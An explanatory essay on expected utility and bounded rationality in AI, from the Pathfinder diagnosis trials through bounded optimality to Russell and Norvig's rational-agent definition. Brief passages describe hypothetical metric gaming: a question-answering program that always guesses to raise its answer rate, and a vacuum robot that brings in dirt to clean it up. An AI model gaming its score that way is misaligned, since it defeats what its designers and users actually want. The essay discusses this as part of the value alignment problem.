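Heckerman and Nathwani used Nathwani's judgment of the same list of features as the standard, rather than the patient's true disease, because in another study a nonexpert's errors in reading the slides had completely hidden the difference between the two versions. This choice removed the problem, but it also meant that Pathfinder could never outscore Nathwani. They concluded that Pathfinder was at least as accurate as its expert, because its average loss of 16 micromorts was not significantly different from his loss of zero. That is weak evidence of equality, since a test with only 53 cases can easily miss a real difference.

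*Evaluation of an Expert-System on Lymph-Node Pathology* (Nathwani, 1997) reported a more realistic trial, in which 19 pathologists diagnosed 30 slides. One group used Pathfinder for the first 15 slides and the other group used it for the last 15. The pathologists' diagnoses matched the one two experts had agreed on 40% of the time with the program and 32% of the time without it (P = 0.02).

| | With Pathfinder | Without Pathfinder |
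|---|---|---|
| First 15 slides | 35% | 27% |
| Last 15 slides | 44% | 37% |

The group with the program was ahead by seven or eight points each time, but even these pathologists got most of the diagnoses wrong. Pathfinder was better than they were at drawing conclusions from a list of features, but it depended on them to recognize the features correctly.

### Advice on evidence and advice on diagnosis

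The evaluation scored Pathfinder on choosing the diagnosis with the highest expected utility, but its designers had it show users only the probabilities and suggestions about what to look for next. They had found that the best diagnosis could change significantly when they replaced one patient's utilities with another's. Nathwani's utilities had taken about 60 hours to work out, and nobody could do that for every patient.

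The suggestions also came from an expected-utility calculation. The value of observing a feature is

Σ P(result) × [EU(best diagnosis given the result) − EU(current diagnosis given the result)],

where the sum runs over the possible results. The program subtracts the cost of observing each feature and suggests the one with the highest net value.

In the earlier example, the patient should get a diagnosis of Hodgkin's, with an expected loss of 18,000 micromorts. Suppose a certain feature occurs in 90% of patients with Hodgkin's and 10% of those with mononucleosis. If the pathologist finds it, the probability of Hodgkin's rises to 50%. If not, the probability falls to about 1%, and the best diagnosis becomes mononucleosis. Looking for the feature reduces the expected loss to 4,800, so it is worth 13,200 micromorts. A second patient dreads unnecessary cancer treatment twice as much, at 40,000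 micromorts. Before the pathologist looks, this patient's best diagnosis is mononucleosis, with an expected loss of 30,000. Looking reduces the loss to 6,600, so it is worth 23,400. The two patients need different diagnoses if the pathologist doesn't look, but the pathologist should look in both cases.

Pathfinder's suggestions seemed similarly stable. In an informal study, the designers replaced Nathwani's utilities with a crude model that penalized only confusing benign with malignant diseases, and the program often made similar suggestions.

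Even this calculation needed a shortcut. With n features left to observe, there are more than 2ⁿ strategies for observing them, so Pathfinder's designers assumed that the pathologist would make a diagnosis after one more observation. The program could therefore overlook two features that were useful only together. Like Simon and his colleagues in their work on factories, the designers had simplified the problem until they could calculate a best choice.

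### What maximizing added

The best evidence on maximizing comes from the 1988 test, in which Heckerman also used simple Bayes to choose the diagnosis with the highest expected utility instead of the most probable disease. The average loss fell from 831 micromorts to 811, but the difference was not significant. Replacing the Dempster–Shafer method with simple Bayes had reduced the loss by 9,756 micromorts, nearly 500 times as much.

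Heckerman warned against applying this result to other fields. The pathologist in the test had recorded all the notable features, so there was usually little doubt. In 20 of the 24 cases, 95% of the probability fell on diseases with the same treatment and outlook, so the most probable diagnosis was nearly always the best one. Maximizing expected utility matters more when the evidence is ambiguous and one mistake is much worse than another, as in the example of Hodgkin's and mononucleosis.

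Both versions of Pathfinder in the later evaluation chose diagnoses by maximizing expected utility, and both used the same utilities. They differed only in their probabilities, so the fall from 340 micromorts to 16 is evidence that better probabilities helped, but the comparison can't show a benefit from maximizing.

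## Why was expected utility proposed as the standard for all of AI, and what became of limited computation?

Doyle and others proposed expected utility as a standard for AI because logic and goals alone gave a program no way to decide which inferences were worth making or which risks were worth taking. They knew that no real machine could calculate the best action in every situation, so some of them began to weigh the computation a decision required against its benefits. By 1995, Russell and Subramanian had given the task of maximizing to the machine's designer, who looks for the best program the machine can run. This kept Simon's point that computation is limited but gave up much of what had made satisficing easy to use.

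### What logic and goals leave out

In *Rationality and Its Roles in Reasoning (Extended Abstract)*, Doyle (1990) outlined the case for putting economic rationality beside logic in AI. He made the full case two years later. He began by pointing out that logic determines whether an inference is sound, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, but not whether the inference is worth making. According to Doyle, a purely logical approach gives a reasoner only one rule: "If it's sound, do it!"

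A program that followed this rule could waste all its time. It could soundly infer "the patient has a fever or the moon is made of cheese" from "the patient has a fever", and keep adding alternatives forever. Such useless inferences do harm because most reasoning has a deadline. Doyle pointed out that a program can sometimes do best by answering "I don't know" at once, because this leaves more time for other questions.

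AI researchers had used heuristics to deal with this problem, and Doyle summed up their guideline as "If it seems useful, do it!" He complained that they had rarely defined usefulness. Researchers who wanted a formal theory therefore had only logic, and some who rejected logic thought they had to reject formal theory as well. Expected utility provided a formal definition of usefulness, under which a heuristic is useful if it raises the expected utility of the program's reasoning.

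Goals have a similar gap, since a goal can't rank two outcomes that both meet it or determine how much risk of failure is acceptable. Doyle thought that efficiency matters in most realistic tasks, so knowing whether a plan reaches the goal is seldom enough.

He still saw a use for goals. Nobody can write down a utility for every circumstance, but a short list of goals gives a program something definite to work toward. He and Michael Wellman proposed connecting goals to utility by defining a goal as a condition that the agent prefers to its opposite, other things being equal. Delivering a parcel today is a goal if the agent would rather deliver it today than not, at the same price and with the same effort. If delivery today costs more, the agent has to consult its preferences.

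Doyle also wanted to keep logic. He proposed using logic to describe the possible inferences and actions, and economics to choose among them.

Doyle acknowledged that decision theory requires a probability for every contingency and a preference between every pair of outcomes, and that by the time a program has calculated the best choice, it may be too late to act. Combining several values into one utility is also hard. He cited a result much like Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, which shows that any method of combining criteria that meets certain reasonable conditions and always gives consistent results lets one criterion decide everything. Somebody therefore has to make the trade-offs by judgment. He added that even famous economists, who know all the arguments, go on defending choices that violate the theory.

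Doyle's argument establishes that a program needs some way to compare outcomes and value its own time. That need not be expected utility, since a program could also choose between inferences using a rule of thumb or a set of minimum standards. The case for expected utility in particular depends on its axioms, and Doyle doubted one of them, completeness. He thought that people facing a situation they have never considered may have no preference yet, and that nobody would call them irrational for it.

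### The designer's preferences and the machine's

Doyle warned that a machine's preferences may differ from those of the people around it. A user may want the machine to be patient and convenient, its designer may want it to sell well and be easy to maintain, and bystanders have their own interests.

Doyle gave several reasons why a machine might not share its designer's preferences, though designers often assume it will. The designer may make a mistake, or the program may distort what the designer meant. The difference may also be deliberate, as when one person builds two agents to compete with each other. A machine may also change its own preferences as it gains experience.

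Suppose a designer wants a program to answer questions correctly and quickly, but scores it only on how many answers it gives per minute. A program that always guesses would be rational by that score but useless to the designer. A machine can therefore be rational without doing what anyone wants. Doyle raised this point to clarify whose utility a theorist is measuring, and did not dwell on the harm that a mismatch could do.

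### Counting the cost of thinking

The British statistician I. J. Good had already suggested a way to include limited computation in decision theory. In his terms, type I rationality maximizes expected utility while ignoring the time and effort spent reasoning, and type II rationality takes them into account. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, dated this distinction to 1952, three years before Simon published his model of satisficing, and credited Good with applying the idea to game-playing programs in 1968.

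Doyle illustrated the difference with an agent that can either calculate which of two options is better or flip a coin. If the right option is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing, then with unlimited time, calculating is worth 10 and flipping a coin is worth 5 on average. If the calculation finishes too late and a late answer is worth nothing, calculating is worth 0 and the agent should flip the coin.

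Most real cases are less extreme, because a program can compute for a while and then act. This works best if the program has a usable answer whenever it stops. In the late 1980s, Eric Horvitz, and separately Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy, studied algorithms that return better answers the longer they run. Dean and Boddy called them "anytime" algorithms.

### When to stop calculating

A program that can stop at any point needs a way to decide when to do so. Horvitz and colleagues compared the expected utility of acting now with the expected utility of acting later:

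value of computing = EU(best action after computing) − EU(best action now) − cost of computing.

Their example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program has to advise whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator without knowing whether she is in mild distress or respiratory failure. If she is put on the ventilator and doesn't need it, she may face a long hospital stay and a high risk of fatal pneumonia. If she is in respiratory failure and doesn't get one, her heart may stop. The program uses a large Bayesian network to calculate the probability of respiratory failure, but the calculation may take longer than she can safely wait.

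Suppose the utilities are as follows.

| | Ventilator | No ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure | 60 | 0 |
| Mild distress | 60 | 100 |

After a rough calculation, the program estimates the probability of respiratory failure at 0.5. Using the ventilator then has an expected utility of 60, and not using it has an expected utility of 50, so the best action now is to use it. The program also estimates that the full calculation would give a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. At 0.9, using the ventilator is still best, with an expected utility of 60. At 0.1, not using it is better, with an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 = 90. The average of 60 and 90 is 75, which is 15 more than the expected utility of acting now, so the full calculation would be worth 15 if it took no time.

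In the model, delay harms only patients who need the ventilator. If waiting for the full calculation lowers the utility of ventilating a patient in respiratory failure by 10, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5, so the program should keep calculating, for a net gain of 10.5. If waiting lowers that utility by 40, the expected loss is 18, and the program should recommend the ventilator at once.

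Pathfinder used nearly the same calculation to estimate the value of looking for another feature in a lymph node. But a pathologist who looks again gets new evidence, while the intensive-care program only works out what its existing evidence implies. An ideal reasoner would already know those implications, and standard decision theory doesn't account for the computation needed to work them out.

The result depends on the program's forecast of where its calculation might end. Horvitz and colleagues suggested that a program could learn to make such forecasts from earlier problems. If the new patient's case is unlike the earlier ones, the forecast may be wrong, and the program may stop too early or too late.

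### Search as a series of decisions

Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same reasoning to games, where a program must decide which moves to examine and when to stop. Their program always has a default move, the one that looks best so far. Examining another position takes time, so it is worthwhile only if the program might then replace the default with a better move.

Suppose the program rates move A at 10 and move B at 7. If another search step could change B's rating by at most 2, the step is worthless, because the program would play A either way. If the step has a one in four chance of raising B to 13 and otherwise leaves it below 10, the expected gain is a quarter of the 3-point improvement over A, or 0.75. The program should take the step if the time used would reduce utility by less than that.

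In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald reported that a program of this kind soundly beat a conventional one at the board game Othello while examining significantly fewer positions. The conventional program used alpha-beta search, which skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. Both programs used the same formula to evaluate positions, so the new one's advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine.

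As a shortcut, the program also calculated the value of each search step as if it would act immediately afterwards. If two steps could each raise B by 2, the program would value each at zero and stop searching, even though together they could raise B to 11 and make it the better move. Russell and Wefald admitted that the assumption was untenable in general, and Doyle mentioned a report by Othar Hansson and Andrew Mayer that the shortcut could make a search perform worse than a random one. Doyle also doubted that the method would carry over easily from games to logical inference, where it can be very hard to estimate how often a method will succeed or how long it will take.

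### Thinking about how to think

Reasoning about reasoning, which AI researchers call metareasoning, also takes time. A program that carefully decides whether to take a search step may spend longer deciding than the step would take. It could first consider whether the decision is worth the time, but this would take time too, and there is no obvious place to stop. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) counts this regress among the best-known paradoxes of bounded rationality.

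Doyle's practical answer was that each higher level of reasoning has less to add to the level below, so most systems use a well-chosen default at the first or second level and go no further. His theoretical answer was that an agent that stops at one level has settled all the higher levels at once. Its stopping point is rational if the agent would still endorse the decision to stop, given the beliefs and preferences it ends up with. This is a way to judge a stopping point afterwards, but it doesn't help the agent find one.

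Another difficulty led Russell and Subramanian to conclude that AI had been optimizing the wrong thing. Choosing the best computation may be harder than solving the original problem. For example, a chess program would need to know a good deal about what its search steps will find in order to choose the ones that lead to the best move in the time available.

### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian distinguished four standards of rationality. They differ in what has to be optimal.

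| Standard | What has to be optimal | Difficulty in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Every action, at the moment the agent takes it | No program can find the best move instantly |
| Calculative rationality | The action the program eventually returns, judged as of when it started thinking | The program may take 10⁵⁰ times too long |
| Metalevel rationality | The combination of computation and action in each decision | Choosing the best computation may take longer than choosing a move |
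| Bounded optimality | The program as a whole, on a given machine | The designer may be unable to find the best program |

They described calculative rationality as the standard that AI researchers had studied. A program that evaluates influence diagrams meets this standard because it eventually returns the choice with the highest expected utility. This may not be good enough when time is short. An essay published by Edge gives the example of deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car, which is not very useful if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

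Metalevel rationality is Russell and Subramanian's interpretation of Good's type II. Horvitz had used the term "bounded optimality" in 1987, and Russell and Subramanian gave it a formal definition. A program l is bounded-optimal if it is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run.

Here M is the machine, and E is a set of environments with a probability for each. V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs l in those environments, and "argmax" means the program for which V is highest. The formula for perfect rationality is almost the same:

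f_opt = argmax V(f, E), over all agent functions f.

This formula allows every function that assigns actions to histories of observations, including those that no machine could compute in time, while the formula for bounded optimality allows only those that M can carry out.

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) different programs, of which a much smaller number play legal chess. At least one of these has the best average result under tournament rules. A program that searched every line of play to the end would not be the best, because it would lose on time. Russell and Subramanian could therefore be sure that a bounded-optimal chess program existed, although they admitted they could not identify it.

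A machine's limits can also change which behavior is best. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If two players with unlimited computing power play a known number of rounds, the only stable outcome is for both to betray every time. Abraham Neyman showed that an essentially cooperative outcome becomes stable if the players are machines with few enough internal states. Russell and Subramanian regarded this as a result about bounded optimality, with a limit on memory instead of speed.

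They treated the utility function as part of the designer's problem, outside the agent, so the best program may contain no utilities or probabilities. Doyle had described habits in much the same way. A soldier who dives to the ground at the whistle of a shell loses little if the shell is harmless, but could die if he stopped to weigh the danger. On a slow enough machine, the bounded-optimal program might consist entirely of such habits.

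This removes the regress from the machine, which no longer has to decide how long to spend deciding. The designer takes over the problem, and the formula does not count the designer's time. That is reasonable for a chess program, if many copies will run for years, but less so for a person with one house to sell.

### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian used a much simpler task than chess to show that a designer could find a bounded-optimal program. A machine reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. If the next letter arrives before the machine has read the current one, it has to act on whatever answer it has. It can also send a letter to a reject bin. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell later defended starting with very restricted machines and environments.

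Suppose the machine has two neural networks, which are programs that learn to recognize patterns from examples. The fast one takes one second and reads 60% of zip codes correctly, while the slow one takes four seconds and reads 95% correctly. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. A letter sent to the right bin is worth 1, and a rejected or misdirected letter is worth 0.

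| Program | Calculation | Expected value per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Fast network only | 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Slow network only | 0.6 × 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Fast network, then slow | 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95 | 0.715 |

Running the fast network first gives the machine an answer to use if the next letter comes early. Russell and Subramanian proved that if the machine knows the deadline, the best program runs only the most accurate network that can finish in time. If each second of delay instead lowers the answer's value by a fixed amount, the best program also runs a single network, the one with the highest quality after subtracting the loss from its running time.

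For unknown deadlines, they gave a method that builds the best sequence from any set of networks, and tested it in a simulation with 40 networks. The best sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence outperformed the single network by about 7% with no extra computing power. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less regular.

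The 7% comes from a simulation that assumed how a network's accuracy depends on its running time, so the figure for a real sorting office might be higher or lower. The proof is more general, but it covers only programs that run ready-made procedures one after another. The designer also has to know how good each procedure is, how long it takes and how the arrival times vary. Russell and Subramanian showed that a learning system could estimate the quality of the procedures from experience with only a small loss of utility, and left estimating the running times and arrival times for later work.

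### The return of the aspiration level

Strict bounded optimality is fragile because a slightly faster machine may need a different program. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well on complex problems as any program does on the original machine.

They then built a "universal" program that meets the weaker standard for many kinds of time pressure. It runs the best program for a deadline of one unit of time, then the best programs for deadlines of two, four, eight and so on. If the ideal program for a task acts at time t, the first deadline at or after t comes before 2t, and all the runs up to and including that one take less than 4t in total. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program therefore has an answer at least as good by time t.

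The program still needs a rule for when to stop. If a result loses value at a steady rate over time, Russell and Subramanian give the program an "aspiration level", and it stops as soon as it completes a procedure of at least that quality. In the mail-sorting example, if each second of delay subtracts 0.05, the slow network is worth 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 and the fast one 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, so the aspiration level should be 0.95. If each second subtracts 0.2, the slow network is worth only 0.15 and the fast one 0.4, so the level should be 0.6.

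The universal program accepts the first answer that meets a preset standard, so it is a satisficer. But the standard comes from maximizing expected utility, as it did for the maximizing house seller, and somebody has to work it out before the program runs.

### Did bounded optimality complete Simon's idea or replace it?

Russell and Subramanian judged that satisficing was useful for describing how real decision-makers choose, but that Simon's work had produced no general account of how a limited agent *should* choose. They acknowledged that researchers had calculated the best aspiration levels for certain problems, but objected that this work varied only that level and treated the rest of the agent's design as fixed.

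This is a fair criticism of satisficing as a prescription, because the rule "take the first option that is good enough" doesn't specify how high to set the standard, how quickly to lower it, or in what order to examine the options. Bounded optimality provides a way to compare answers to these questions, and to compare a satisficer with other kinds of programs.

Some of Simon's statements suggest that he would have welcomed such a comparison. In *On How to Decide What to Do* (1978), he urged economists to study how people and organizations reach decisions, and recommended methods from AI and computational complexity theory. Russell and Subramanian quote him as writing that the overall problem is to find the "least-cost or best-return decision, net of computational costs". In 1975 he and Joseph Kadane had also derived the most efficient order in which to search when any solution will do, which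 amounts to finding the best search procedure for a satisficer.

Russell and Subramanian read Simon's remark about computational costs as a version of type II rationality, which concerns the best way to make a single decision. In a footnote, they conceded that Simon and Good might have meant the best design for an agent in general. If so, Russell and Subramanian's own definition would be close to what Simon had in mind.

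Other parts of Simon's work fit bounded optimality less well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 1955 aim of describing rational behavior compatible with the information and computing power that real organisms have. Bounded optimality accounts for a machine's computing power and what it can observe, but the machine's designer needs a probability for each environment and a single utility scale for everything that might happen. Simon had introduced satisficing for choosers who lack these, such as the job-seeker with no common scale for comparing salary and climate.

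Doyle suggested another way to formalize satisficing, as choosing an option that is probably close to the best. This also changes the idea, because a satisficer compares an option with a standard and doesn't need to estimate how good the best option is.

Bounded optimality therefore completes Simon's argument about computing power but replaces his argument about information. It is most convincing when the designer knows much more than the machine can work out in time, as in the sorting office. It is less useful to a person who must design their own way of choosing and knows no more when designing it than they will when they choose.

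The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd, who defend simple heuristics, raised a related objection in their 1999 book *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*. They criticized theories in which the mind stops searching once further search is no longer worthwhile. They argued that working out when to stop can take even more knowledge and computation than optimizing without limits. They preferred to study which simple rules people use and in which environments those rules work well.

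The objection is strong against metareasoning, where the program does this work in the limited time it has to decide. It is weaker against bounded optimality, because the finished program may be as simple as any heuristic. But the designer can still get the probabilities wrong, and a program that is optimal for the wrong environment may do worse than a cruder one, as happened to the house seller who misjudged the odds of a high offer.

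### Bounded optimality as a theory of people

Simon began with evidence that people don't maximize, but some psychologists have since used bounded optimality to argue that they do, within the limits of their brains. Lewis, Howes and Singh presented their theory of "computational rationality" as Russell and Subramanian's definition applied to the human mind instead of a machine.

*Resource-rational analysis* (2020) similarly aims to explain how the mind can be so capable and yet seem so irrational. Suppose a person estimates an unknown number by starting from a familiar one and adjusting it. They may stop too soon, which biases their answer toward the starting point. Stopping there could still be the best policy if each further adjustment takes more effort than the extra accuracy is worth. Lieder (2020) drew the possible minds as points in a pyramid, with a line between those that a human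 brain could run and those that would need more computing power. On this view, a fair test of human rationality compares people only with the minds that a brain could run.

A researcher can make almost any behavior look optimal by choosing suitable limits and utilities. Doyle had noted the same problem with ordinary economic rationality, where a theorist can apparently find preferences that make any history of choices rational. Explaining behavior as optimal within limits is therefore more convincing if the researcher separately measures the time and effort that thinking takes, or uses the theory to predict choices in new situations.

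Russell and Wefald proposed in their 1991 book, *Do the Right Thing*, to redefine AI as the design of bounded-optimal agents, according to a summary by Furcy (1999). Russell and Subramanian repeated the proposal in 1995 but acknowledged that it might not last. Researchers have not agreed on this definition. Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi surveyed work on rationality in AI in 2025 and found that the field still had no unified definition of a rational agent.

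## How did Russell and Norvig's textbook define AI?

In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (published at the end of 1994 but dated 1995), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined AI as the study of agents that perceive and act. Their ideal agent always takes the action with the highest expected score. The book introduces this ideal in chapter 2, long before it teaches utility in chapter 16. An agent can meet this ideal without a utility function in its program, but some later course notes don't make that distinction.

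### One framework for a scattered field

Nils Nilsson once said that AI might be called "twelve topics in search of a subject" (quoted in *Nilsson's New Synthesis*, a column about teaching AI). Russell and Norvig made the agent the common subject. Pollack (1995), in *Book Review*, noted that the jacket called their textbook "the intelligent agent book". In 932 pages, they covered search, logic, planning, uncertainty, learning, language, vision and robotics, and considered how each technique could serve an agent. In the preface to the second edition, they called "a modern approach" a rather empty phrase and explained that it meant they had tried to fit what was known into a common framework. They apologized to researchers whose subfields had become harder to recognize.

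The opening chapter sorts approaches to AI by whether they concern thinking or acting, and by whether they compare a machine with people or with an ideal standard, which Russell and Norvig call rationality.

| | Judged against people | Judged against an ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Reproduce the steps of human thought | Draw correct conclusions by logic |
| Acting | Pass for a person in conversation, as in Alan Turing's test | Take the best action, given what the agent knows |

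Russell and Norvig chose to define AI in terms of acting rationally. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the third edition, they gave two reasons. First, acting rationally is more general than reasoning correctly, because a person who jerks a hand away from a hot stove acts rationally without drawing any conclusion. Second, the standard of rationality is mathematically well defined, while human behavior is the sum of everything humans do. They compared the choice to the history of flight, which succeeded once inventors stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics.

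The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the mathematics is exact only once somebody has assigned each outcome a score and a probability, which nobody has done for most real tasks.

Russell and Norvig's sorting of earlier textbook definitions is also open to question, because they listed Winston's 1992 definition under "thinking rationally" even though it includes acting.

### The rational agent and its score

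The second chapter, *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), defines an ideal rational agent as one that takes the action with the highest expected score on its performance measure, given its built-in knowledge and everything it has perceived so far. Which action is rational therefore depends on the performance measure, the agent's perceptions to date, its knowledge of the environment and the actions available to it.

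This list does not include time or computing power, which is surprising because Russell and Subramanian published their definition of bounded optimality in the same year. Read literally, the textbook's definition describes perfect rationality. In the third edition's *Introduction*, Russell and Norvig concede that perfect rationality is not feasible in complicated environments, but they adopt it as a starting point for most of the book and leave limited rationality to two chapters.

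The definition allows for ignorance. In one example, a man in Paris sees a friend across an empty street and starts to cross, and a cargo door falls off a passing airliner and crushes him. Crossing was still rational, because he could not have foreseen the door. But ignorance does not excuse someone who crosses a busy road without looking, because the risk is too great and looking first would have raised the expected score.

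Russell and Norvig wanted outside observers to set the performance measure, because an agent that judged itself might be deluded, like people who decide that they never wanted what they failed to get. But observers can also choose badly. In a footnote, Russell and Norvig warned that if a vacuum cleaner were scored by the amount of dirt it collected in a shift, a clever machine would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. The owner wants a clean floor, which is harder to measure.

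One of the chapter's exercises gives a more careful score: 100 points for each piece of dirt, minus 1 for each action, and minus 1,000 if the machine is away from home when it turns itself off. In another, each square of the room has a 5% chance of being dirty. Cleaning a dirty square gains 99 points (100 minus 1 for the action), so visiting an unexplored square gains 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 points on average, before subtracting 1 for each move. A detour is therefore worthwhile only if it adds no more than four moves.

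### Four designs for a taxi driver

A table that listed the right action for every possible history of perceptions would meet the definition, but no one could build it, because even a table for chess would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. Russell and Norvig described four more practical designs, which they illustrated with an automated taxi.

| Design | What the program uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex agent | If-then rules about what it perceives now | Brakes when the car in front shows its brake lights |
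| Reflex agent with internal state | Rules, plus a memory and knowledge of how the world changes | Keeps track of a car in the next lane while looking elsewhere |
| Goal-based agent | A goal, plus predictions of what its actions will do | Takes the turn that leads to the passenger's destination |
| Utility-based agent | A utility for each predicted outcome | Trades speed against safety |

The designer of a reflex agent works out the right responses in advance. A goal-based agent is slower but adapts more easily. If it starts to rain, a goal-based taxi can update its estimate of how well its brakes work and adjust all the behavior that depends on them, whereas a programmer would have to rewrite many of a reflex agent's rules.

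Russell and Norvig, like Doyle, argued that goals alone are not enough. An agent also needs utilities when its goals conflict or when it can't be certain of achieving any of them.

### Where heuristic search and satisficing went

The textbook treated search and planning as the subfields for finding sequences of actions for goal-based agents. It classed programs for games such as chess, which have to compare many positions, as utility-based.

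Russell and Norvig also classified environments, which helps explain why the early programs didn't need probabilities. Chess without a clock is accessible, since the player can see everything relevant; deterministic, since each move has one result; and static, since the board doesn't change while the player thinks. Proving theorems, the Logic Theorist's task, has the same properties. Taxi driving and medical diagnosis have none of them. Heuristic search therefore remained central, but students now learned it as a method for agents that know what their actions will do.

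In the third edition's *Introduction*, Russell and Norvig used the General Problem Solver (GPS) to illustrate thinking humanly, because Newell and Simon cared more about matching people's reasoning steps than about getting correct answers. Russell and Norvig also credited GPS with carrying out a procedure from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* for reasoning back from an end to the means. GPS had become an early example of a goal-based agent, with the limitations of that design.

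The 1995 chapter on agents doesn't use the word "satisficing", and it mentions Simon only in the historical notes at the end, for his distinction between reasoning well with limited resources and choosing what is objectively best. But Russell and Norvig conceded the main practical advantage of satisficing. A utility-based agent may have to compare several courses of action, while a goal-based agent can "pick an action right away if it satisfies the goal". Simon's 1955 model used the same stopping rule, but with an aspiration level that adjusts to experience.

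### When to leave for the airport

The book's main example of why goals and logic are not enough is a trip to the airport. *Uncertainty* (2004), a set of lecture slides that follow the book, covers the problem of deciding how long before a flight to leave. Traffic reports are unreliable, tires go flat and nobody knows what other drivers will do. A program that uses only logic can conclude that 25 minutes is enough, which may well be false, or that it is enough if there is no accident on the bridge, it doesn't rain and the tires hold, which is true but doesn't help the traveler decide. McCarthy's advice taker had avoided this problem in 1958 because its premises stated that he could drive anywhere in the county.

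Under the principle of maximum expected utility, the traveler instead chooses the plan with the highest expected utility, given the available evidence. Suppose catching the flight has a utility of 100, missing it has a utility of 0, and waiting reduces utility by an amount that depends on how early the traveler leaves.

| Leave | Chance of catching the flight | Cost of waiting | Expected utility |
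|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes ahead | 0.95 | 5 | 95 − 5 = 90 |
| 180 minutes ahead | 0.99 | 15 | 99 − 15 = 84 |
| A day ahead | 0.9999 | 60 | 99.99 − 60 = about 40 |

The traveler should leave 90 minutes ahead. A logically rational agent would choose none of these plans, because none is certain to succeed, just as it would choose neither of the monkey's boxes. If it ignored the risks and aimed to save time, it would choose the latest departure.

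The best plan depends on the value of catching the flight and the chance of catching it. If catching it is worth more than 250, the best plan is to leave 180 minutes ahead, and above about 4,500 it is to leave a day ahead. *Making decisions under uncertainty* (2004), from the same course, puts the chance of success at only 0.70 for 90 minutes and 0.95 for 120. With those figures and a waiting penalty of 8 for 120 minutes, leaving 120 minutes ahead has an expected utility of 87, compared with 65 for 90 minutes.

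The example is a strong argument against relying on logic alone, but a weaker one against satisficing. A traveler who wants at least a 90% chance of catching the flight and at most two hours of travel and waiting would accept the 90-minute plan in the table without putting a value on the flight. But this traveler has no way to tell whether 90% is the right standard, because that depends on how bad it would be to miss the flight.

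### Doing the best it can without a utility function

The book's chapters on uncertainty state the standard more strongly than the chapter on agents does. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty* (2023), a reader's notes on a later edition, an agent is rational "if and only if" it chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The 1995 definition concerns only what the agent does, whereas this wording can sound like a description of a program that calculates expected utilities.

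Russell and Norvig's example is the square-root key on a calculator. The right action is to display a number whose square equals the input, accurate to about 15 decimal places. A few lines of code can do this by repeatedly improving a guess. The calculator does as well as any agent could on this task, although its program contains no utilities, probabilities or performance measure. Russell and Norvig also counted a clock as a simple agent that nearly always does the right thing. A passage from a later edition, reproduced in *FAIKR Intelligent Agents*, describes designs in which the performance measure is entirely implicit, so that "the agent may do the right thing, but it doesn't know why".

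The vacuum cleaner could work in the same way. Its designer can calculate that the longest worthwhile detour is four moves, and then give the machine only the rule "explore another square if the detour is at most four moves". The machine would make the same choices as one that did the calculation itself.

In the same chapter, Russell and Norvig also promise to show later that "any rational agent can be described as possessing a utility function". Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, this claim is about how an observer can describe the agent, and the function need not exist anywhere in the machine. Some teachers have dropped this distinction. *decision making*, a set of course slides, equates rational agents with utility-based agents, although utility-based agents are only one of four designs in the textbook.

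Having an explicit utility function doesn't make an agent rational either. A taxi that maximizes a utility function based only on speed is a utility-based agent, but it would score badly on a performance measure that included passenger safety. In the chapter's first exercise, students have to explain the difference between a performance measure and a utility function.

### The later editions and the "standard model"

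New editions followed in 2003, 2010 and 2020. The fourth edition appears to be the latest, and Pearson, the publisher, was still listing it in May 2026.

The definition of a rational agent hardly changed. *aima intelligent agents* (2024), another reader's notes, gives the same four factors in nearly the same wording as in 1995. It also records advice that the first edition's chapter only implied with its vacuum cleaner example, that designers should base the performance measure on what they want to happen in the environment, not on how they think the agent should behave.

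For the second edition, Russell and Norvig added economics, game theory and control theory to their account of the field's origins, and expanded their coverage of Markov decision processes, which are models of repeated choice under uncertainty. In the preface to the third edition, they thanked many people for their comments, including Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both wrote about the risks of advanced AI.

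According to *What is AI?*, notes that closely follow the opening chapter of the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig called this approach the "standard model", in which people supply an objective and the machine does whatever best achieves it. They judged that the model had been a useful guide for research but was probably wrong in the long run, because it assumes that people can specify the objective completely and correctly. Chess and shortest-path problems have a built-in objective, but driving a car among people doesn't, and objectives become harder to specify as machines take on more real-world tasks. They called the task of matching a machine's objectives to people's real preferences the value alignment problem.

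Russell and Norvig had already described the danger in the first edition (1995), in a footnote about dirt, where they warned designers to choose a better measure. By 2020 they doubted that designers could be relied on to find one.

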